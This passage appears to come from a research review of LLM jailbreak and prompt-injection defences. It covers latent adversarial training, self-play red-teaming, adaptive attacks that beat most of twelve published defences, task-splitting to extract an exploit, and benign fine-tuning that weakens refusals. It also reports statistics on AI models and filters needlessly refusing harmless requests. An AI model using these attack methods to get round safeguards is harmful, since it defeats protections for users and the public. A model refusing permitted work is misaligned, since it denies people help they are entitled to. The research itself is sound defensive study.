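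Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, kept an attacker in the training loop but let it change activations instead of words. Write the model as two parts, $f_\theta$ for the earlier layers and $g_\theta$ for the later ones. For a harmful prompt $x$ with a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$, the attacker looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the harmful reply likely:

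$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

The model then learns to give the safe reply in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is small when the model is likely to give the stated reply, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Activations are continuous, so training can use the gradient to find $\delta^{*}$ directly, without GCG's slow search over whole tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method used nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as much.

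In the version tested against jailbreaks, the attacker disturbed four layers at once, and the model also trained against disturbances to its input. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of prefilling fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, that of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of many-shot jailbreaks combined with GCG from 16.5% to zero. Many-shot examples work by shifting the activations of a harmful request, so training under shifted activations is a plausible defence against them. But ordinary refusal training on the same data had already achieved much of the reduction, cutting the success rate of prefilling to 13.5% and that of the combined attack to 3.3%. The extra protection lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2.5 percentage points.

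### Reasoning about safety rules before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before their final answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models to use these steps for safety. OpenAI taught the models the text of its safety rules and trained them to work out which ones apply before replying. The models don't have to decide within their first few words whether to refuse, so they have a chance to recognize a disguised harmful request.

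The supervised stage relies on a teacher, a capable reasoning model. The teacher receives a prompt $p$ together with the relevant rules, and writes a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$. A judge usually discards unsafe answers. The developer then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the model to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(c,a\mid p)\big]$$

The model has to learn to recall the rules because they appear in the reasoning but not in the prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes the same approach in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, followed by reinforcement learning in which a judge model supplies the reward.

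Learning to reason doesn't by itself make a model safe. DeepSeek-R1's training included a dedicated safety reward model, trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of any safety-specific training for the smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Researchers outside OpenAI did not have its rules or data. *STAR-1* (2025) offers an open substitute with 1,000 training examples. Its rules cover eight categories of harm and draw on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each category has an objective and instructions for handling requests.

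In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training on small models, using the same harmful prompts for both. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. WildJailbreak consists of harmful requests disguised with tactics found in real conversations, and HellaSwag tests common sense with harmless questions.

| Further training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Average tokens per HellaSwag answer |
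|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 29 |
| Refusal training | 23.3% | 30 |
| Reasoning about rules | 11.7% | 317 |
| EASE | 6.9% | 31 |

Compared with refusal training, reasoning halved the attack success rate but made answers to harmless questions about ten times longer. EASE avoids most of this extra length by reasoning selectively. Shi and colleagues found the disguised requests that a refusal-trained model failed to refuse, then trained the model to reason about similar requests and answer everything else directly. The trained model used reasoning on about 80% of WildJailbreak prompts and on none of the ordinary questions.

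Selective reasoning saved tokens but doesn't explain the lower attack success rate, which was already 6.5% before that stage. Shi and colleagues credit their choice of teacher. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model taught the small model better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the small model couldn't follow the larger one's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teachers give safer answers themselves. These findings are compatible, because the safest model isn't necessarily the easiest to learn from. The 2026 paper also traces the unsafe behaviour that remains after this kind of training to the student's base model. The EASE figures may somewhat overstate the method's safety, because the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data and judged the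 results.

OpenAI has since changed the goal of its safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse makes it brittle when the user's intent is unclear. They instead judge the model during training by whether its output is safe. OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework, and who might be planning a holiday display or building explosives. A model trained this way can give a safe, general answer without first determining the user's intent.

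OpenAI introduced this training with GPT-5 and reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training. In principle, it should also make disguising a harmful request less effective, because hiding its intent doesn't make a dangerous reply safer.

### Training attacker and defender together

Latent adversarial training uses an attacker that adapts, but it may produce activations that no real prompt could cause. In self-play, the attacker adapts the prompts it writes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender.

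In each round, the model first acts as the attacker. It receives a plain request, reasons privately about how to disguise it, and writes the disguised version. The same model then acts as the defender. It sees only the disguised prompt, reasons privately, and replies. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. Reinforcement learning then updates the shared weights for both roles.

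Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites some of these to look suspicious, and gains if the defender refuses them. Without harmless requests, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

The defender gets a reward of $h$ if its reply is harmless and $-h$ if it is harmful. It also gets $f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and $-f$ for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total.

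| Request | Defender | Total if the reply is harmless | Total if the reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | $h+f$ | – |
| Harmful | answers | $h-f$ | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | refuses | $h-f$ | – |
| Harmless | answers | $h+f$ | $-h+f$ |

A defender that refuses every request earns $h$ on average against an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, while one that refuses only the harmful ones earns $h+f$. The table also shows that a harmless answer to a harmful request earns only $h-f$, the same as refusing a harmless request. Self-RedTeam therefore discourages the partial, safe answers that OpenAI now trains its models to give.

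Two smaller rewards are independent of this contest. The attacker and the defender are both rewarded for keeping their private reasoning separate from their answer. The attacker is also rewarded for preserving the intent of the original request, so that the defender keeps seeing a balanced mix of requests.

### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that self-play would end in a safe model if it reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The proof uses a simpler reward $r$, which is $-1$ for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A refusal gets 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. Let $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$ be the defender's average reward when the attacker uses policy $\pi_A$ and the defender uses policy $\pi_D$. The defender tries to raise $V$ and the attacker to lower it.

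The theorem says that at an equilibrium $(\pi_A^{*},\pi_D^{*})$, the defender's reply to every possible prompt has $r\ge 0$. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $y_0$, so that $r=-1$ there.
2. An attacker that always sent $y_0$ would bring $V$ down to $-1$. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching to this policy, so $V(\pi_A^{*},\pi_D^{*})$ must already be $-1$.
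3. A defender that refused everything would earn zero against any attacker.
4. The defender could therefore raise its reward from $-1$ to zero by switching to refusal. But at equilibrium no player can gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

The argument also holds for the two-part reward in the table if $h$ is larger than $f$, because a refusal then always gets a positive reward and a harmful reply always gets a negative one.

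In this guarantee, "safe" means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful reply that the reward model fails to detect counts as safe. Liu and colleagues also point out that the theorem describes the end point of training and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

A third gap is that the proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, while language models sample their replies. With sampling, equilibrium only rules out a low average reward on prompts the attacker doesn't use. If the reply to such a prompt scored $-1$ one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, the average would be 0.35, so equilibrium could still allow the occasional unsafe reply.

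The theorem's game also omits the extra rewards for format and preserved intent. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as constraints on which policies the players may use, and argue that the theorem still applies. One constraint they suggest is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. This would rule out refusing everything, the policy that step 3 depends on. The proof would then need another fallback policy, such as refusing every harmful request and answering every harmless one safely.

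### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with the same reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. They also tried each method with an added SFT loss on 30,000 harmless prompts paired with the original model's responses. This pulls the model back towards its earlier way of answering. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 14B. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona without restrictions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a strong reference model, after adjusting for length.

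| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Attack success on DAN | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts with supervised loss | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with supervised loss | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Without the supervised loss, self-play was clearly the stronger of the two, but it badly damaged the model's conversational ability. Adding the supervised loss restored that ability but removed some of the protection, and self-play then still led on WildJailbreak but no longer on DAN. The smaller Qwen 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models show the same pattern, with a lead on WildJailbreak and practically none on DAN or HarmBench's ready-made attacks.

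The comparison may also favour self-play. The starting requests were undisguised, and only the attacker's rewrites added disguises. If the fixed-prompt version trained on those requests unchanged, its training included no disguised ones. A version trained on a fixed set of varied jailbreaks would have been a stronger baseline.

The supervised loss didn't restore everything. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions about format or length, the 14B model scored 80.4% before training and 74.3% after self-play with the supervised loss.

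Results were mixed on other models, all trained with the supervised loss. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen model's rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% against PAIR, but only from 88% to 80% against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns. The paper's headline claim of reductions of up to 95% matches Llama's result on undisguised requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

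Liu and colleagues have reasonable evidence that their model did not just learn to score well with the judge used in training, which can happen when there is only one judge. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, but still tested it with WildGuard, attack success on WildJailbreak was slightly lower, at 44.1%. Resistance to PAIR and X-Teaming attacks, which other judges scored, also improved.

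Training against a changing opponent also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, in 86.3% of its prompts. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender also caused a problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused about 25% of the requests to write an attack, apparently because the model's safety training carried over into the attacking role. The Qwen models almost never refused.

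Liu and colleagues also compared their method with the two that work on activations. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The XSTest figures are the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Method | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 67.5% | 92.4% | 24.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
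| Circuit breakers | 31.2% | 93.6% | 25.7% |
| Self-play with supervised loss | 19.2% | 94.8% | 22.0% |

The result for latent adversarial training contradicts that of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. They used a slightly older model and a different test, in which GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the method is very sensitive to its setup.

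Circuit breakers did better in this comparison than Liu and colleagues' description of "limited impact" implies. On Llama they preserved conversational ability best, and on DAN they let through 5.0% of attacks, compared with 21.3% for self-play. On Qwen2.5 7B they had almost no effect. Liu and colleagues note that these methods depend on choosing the right layers for each model, so this failure may be due more to the settings than to the method. Self-play needed no such adjustment, which is a practical advantage.

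### MAGIC: separate attacker and defender

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that giving one set of weights two opposing goals makes the updates conflict, so they train the attacker and defender as separate models. Because an untrained attacker often refuses to write attacks, they first train it with SFT on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then alternate between training the defender and training the attacker, keeping the other model frozen each time.

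The reward resembles Self-RedTeam's. For each prompt, the model in training produces a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the update depends on how each compares with the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely.

Wen and colleagues also aim for a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This closes the gap left by random sampling. Such a defender never gives a reply with negative reward, because it could refuse instead and earn at least zero. The theorem still depends on the judge, and Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large models.

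In the main comparison on Qwen2.5 7B, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 70.1% of the time against the original model, 44.2% against Self-RedTeam and 19.8% against MAGIC. But the judge was Qwen3Guard, which also supplied MAGIC's training reward, whereas Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard. With GPT-4o as the judge on a different set of attacks, MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was smaller. PAIR succeeded 44.4% of the time against the original model, 31.9% against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC. For X-Teaming, which counts as successful on a request if any of ten strategies works, the rates were 94.9%, 89.9% and 85.4%, respectively.

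In MAGIC's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, training the defender against an attacker that kept learning mainly reduced unnecessary refusals. Full MAGIC had a higher attack success rate on WildJailbreak (19.8%) than a defender trained against a frozen attacker or one trained only on undisguised requests (both 12.7%). But it answered 96.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look like attacks, while the defender trained against a frozen attacker answered 91.6% and the one trained on undisguised requests answered 49.6%.

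## How well do trained defences hold, and what do they cost in needless refusals?

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which can make a weak defence look strong. A filter that had only memorised the 100 prompts on such a list would get an attack success rate of 0%, but an attacker might get past it by rewording one of them. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence fails.

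Let $R_D(S)$ be the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack in the set $S$ beats defence $D$. A fixed list $L$ is a small part of the set $A$ of everything an attacker could try, so

$$R_D(L)\le R_D(A)$$

A test on old attacks measures the left side, but security depends on the right side, which nobody can compute because $A$ is far too large. An adaptive attack usually gives a better estimate because it searches $A$ for prompts that work. Even if that search fails, a better one might succeed, so an adaptive attack can only show that a defence is broken.

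### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human attackers.

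Only two of the 12 defences guard against jailbreaks: circuit breakers and RPO, which optimises a protective system prompt. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads for its user, such as an email, to make the model act against that user.

An attacker trained with reinforcement learning defeated the circuit breakers defence on 100% of the requests tested. The attacker was a language model with no safety alignment, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence at the start. In each session, it tried a prompt, received the reply and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It ran 32 sessions for each request, and training updated its weights between sessions.

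The two defences that train models against prompt injection did no better. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the search method succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on attacks computed in advance also failed to generalise. In that work, only training that optimised new attacks as training progressed gave meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it used. Latent adversarial training and self-play also generate attacks during training, so they may be more robust, but neither was among the 12 defences.

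The search method was also used to attack defences added around a finished model. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for models that use tools. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The last column is the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

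| Added defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

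PIGuard offered the most protection but nearly halved the number of tasks the model completed. PromptGuard barely reduced that number, but it stopped very few attacks.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show even more clearly why the fixed test misleads. With no added defence, the template never worked, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have got a perfect score if tested on GPT-5 Mini with the template alone.

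The human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes in the online contest, which covered only prompt injection. Between them, they beat every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the search method also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29 with up to 800 queries. The best participant who tried all 29 beat 75% of them, so the human advantage came largely from having many people try.

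### What the results leave open

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers far more computing power and information than most real attackers have. In the search against filters, for example, the attackers could see each filter's confidence score. The researchers defend this as normal practice in security research, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Many of the successful searches also needed only a few dozen queries, which weakens the objection that the attackers were unrealistically strong.

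The success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers tested them with different benchmarks, models and attacks. Only one of the 12, circuit breakers, was a trained defence against jailbreaks, so the study's evidence on such defences is narrower than its headline result suggests. But Crescendo, the attack that escalates over several turns, had already beaten circuit breakers more than half the time, so this study is not the only evidence that they can be beaten.

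A defence that can be beaten may still be worth having if it makes a successful attack take much longer. In the contest, fewer than 1% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded, although each challenge was beaten at least once. The rate was just as low without Spotlighting, so the low rate is due to the model. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are useful as part of a larger defence.

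Some researchers now test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) proposes a detector based on the geometry of a model's internal representations. Its tests added a term to GCG's objective that rewarded prompts for evading detection. These attacks reached an average success rate of 0.74 against earlier defences, while the new detector performed well against them. But this is weak evidence of security, because the tests used only GCG, an unreliable method, on Llama 2.

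A defence that works on one model may not work on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested a defence that paraphrases the user's prompt. Paraphrasing cut attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral 7B, attack success rose from 50% to 60%, although the Mistral figures are provisional and come from a rule-based judge.

### How current frontier models stand

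The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the strongest commercial systems with the cooperation of their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they examined. Under these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would.

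The effort needed to jailbreak a system had risen sharply in some cases. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and defences were usually weaker outside biology.

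More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack contest, AISI found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). Developers' effort in building and testing defences seemed to matter much more. AISI argues that even imperfect defences can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely accessible, giving society time to prepare. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the human effort needed to break a system may become a less useful measure of its security.

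AISI tested whole systems, in which safety training is only one layer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports some of the layers separately. The model alone responded harmlessly to 94.67% of plain harmful requests in seven languages, and to 99.53% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's chat site. Neither figure includes the filters that run alongside the finished product.

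The model was weaker in long conversations, where a simulated user tried to steer it towards harm. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without the chat site's system prompt and 94% with it. Reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that academic or historical framing could make it more willing to help. Companies that build their own products on the model do not automatically get the chat site's system prompt, so the lower figures are relevant to them.

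For cybersecurity, Anthropic adds a two-stage filter. A small classifier reads the model's internal activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older, less capable Claude model answers when a conversation is blocked.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours attacking this combined system with over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, the testers eventually obtained an exploit by splitting the work into requests that each looked legitimate and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Such attacks are hard to filter because the aim isn't clear from any single request. Anthropic expects less capable models could produce comparable results unaided.

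Filters can also be updated quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted US export controls. That is a high rate, but it is for one known attack, and a different attack might succeed much more often.

### Testing for needless refusals

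A test of over-refusal needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, since even a very cautious model will answer requests that look harmless. XSTest, one of the most widely used tests, combines 250 such prompts with 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it with a judge that labels refusal and harm separately.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds training data of this kind from 18 types of prompt, including words with two meanings, violent verbs applied to objects, historical discussion and satire. An automatic judge removes harmful prompts, and a second check removes prompts to which the model being trained gave no suitable answer. The second check keeps out bad answers but may also discard the prompts the model most needs to learn from.

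Alarming wording can greatly increase needless refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 59% for harmless prompts with alarming wording and 8% for those without it.

Frontier models can refuse far fewer harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none when used alone and 0.34% with the chat site's system prompt. A rate of zero may mean the test is now too easy to distinguish between good models. The tests also leave out the production filters, which can block a request the model itself would answer.

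These filters have caused needless refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. By August it had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

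When harmful use is rare, even a low false-positive rate can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the method would flag 78 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones. This is manageable when a flag leads only to further review, but a filter that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block harmless ones.

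### Does safety training make models worse at reasoning?

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with harm, a loss that researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the change in reasoning performance as

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is reasoning performance, $\theta_0$ are the weights before safety training and $\theta$ are the weights after it. If $\Delta_r$ is negative, its size is the tax. A model that scored 80% on mathematics problems before safety training and 76% afterwards would have paid four percentage points.

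*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two different safety datasets. The dataset that made the model safer also caused the larger loss of general ability. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, was the best remedy they tested, though a slight loss remained.

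The survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss, but this evidence does not show that the loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The size of the loss varies with the method. For example, Llama 3 8B lost some general knowledge after latent adversarial training, whereas circuit breakers barely affected its conversational ability.

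One likely cause of the loss is safety data that doesn't resemble the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that training on reasoning and answers written by people or other models gives a worse balance between safety and reasoning. Such training may change how the model reasons in general as well as how it handles harmful requests. The paper's remedy is to rewrite the examples to fit the model's own outputs.

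*ThinkSafe* (2026) steers the model towards refusal, then has it generate its own safety data. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than online reinforcement learning, with comparable reasoning ability and much less training time. The model is very small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### When safety and usefulness trade off

A model can refuse more harmful requests by becoming quicker to refuse everything, or by becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The first always costs usefulness, and the second need not. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the ability to tell them apart as

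$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ is the share of harmless requests refused, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the simplest version of the theory, if a model only becomes more willing to refuse, $H$ and $F$ rise but $d'$ stays the same.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that instructions seem to mainly affect how readily a model refuses. The prompts it tests range from a vague request to put safety first to explicit rules about when to ask a clarifying question.

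Training can make a model both more resistant to attacks and less prone to needless refusals. One example is decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), which teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. The table gives $d'$ values calculated from DeRTa's published results, with every failed attack counted as a refusal. The values are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different tests.

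| Training of Llama 3 70B | Attacks resisted | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 29.4% | 18.8% | 0.3 |
| DeRTa | 91.2% | 64.0% | 1.0 |
| DeRTa with 200 XSTest prompts | 86.8% | 18.0% | 2.0 |

DeRTa alone made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart but also much more likely to refuse. With the added XSTest prompts, the model did better on both measures than one given standard training.

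Anthropic's recent models show a similar mixture. These are the rates for each model alone, without a system prompt or filters:

| Model | Harmless response to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% |

In the first three rows, each gain in safety came with more needless refusals. But Fable 5 was at least as safe as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and refused fewer harmless requests than either, so their extra refusals were not necessary for safety.

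It is harder for filters to resist attacks without refusing harmless requests when attackers can see that they have been blocked. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologised for using some safeguards that users couldn't see. The company had chosen them because they could be targeted more narrowly and produced very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean blocking more harmless requests until the classifiers improved.

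## Why does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken safety?

Fine-tuning changes the weights set by safety training, so some loss of safety is not surprising, but it is less obvious why training on recipes, summaries and coding exercises should make a model more willing to help with fraud. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the explanations into those about the model and those about the data. The model may forget its safety training, or some harmless examples may affect it in the same way as harmful ones. The new data may also resemble the original safety data, or train the model to answer requests it would have refused. More than one of these explanations can be true.

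### Three levels of risk

Qi and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in 2023, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

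| Risk level | Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 2 | Ten examples teaching an obedient identity | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| 3 | Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| 3 | Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Ten openly harmful examples and five updates to its weights were enough to bring Llama 2 to 50.0%. With Alpaca, larger updates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not always do so. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might be in tension, but tested neither idea.

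Both models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples raised the rate by at least ten points in all 21 versions of the seven models in the main comparison, with a median rise of 22 points. Two narrower datasets, GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), mostly changed the rate by a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

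The training method matters as much as the data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Chance also affects the outcome. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, and the results for the same model and data differed by up to 26 points.

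### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on new data. But a model can perform worse without having lost the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can sometimes restore a skill that seemed lost. A fine-tuned model might no longer recognise a harmful request, or it might recognise the request and answer anyway, and the attack success rate would be the same in both cases.

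Cao and colleagues separated these possibilities with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had linked to harmfulness and refusal: the last token of the request, and the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. Cao and colleagues then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how much of the original separation remained:

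$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average probe score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds as well as before.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.87 in the versions that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those whose refusals had weakened. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side there, while harmless requests had stayed in place. Across all versions, the more the attack success rate rose, the less separation remained (rank correlation of $-0.87$).

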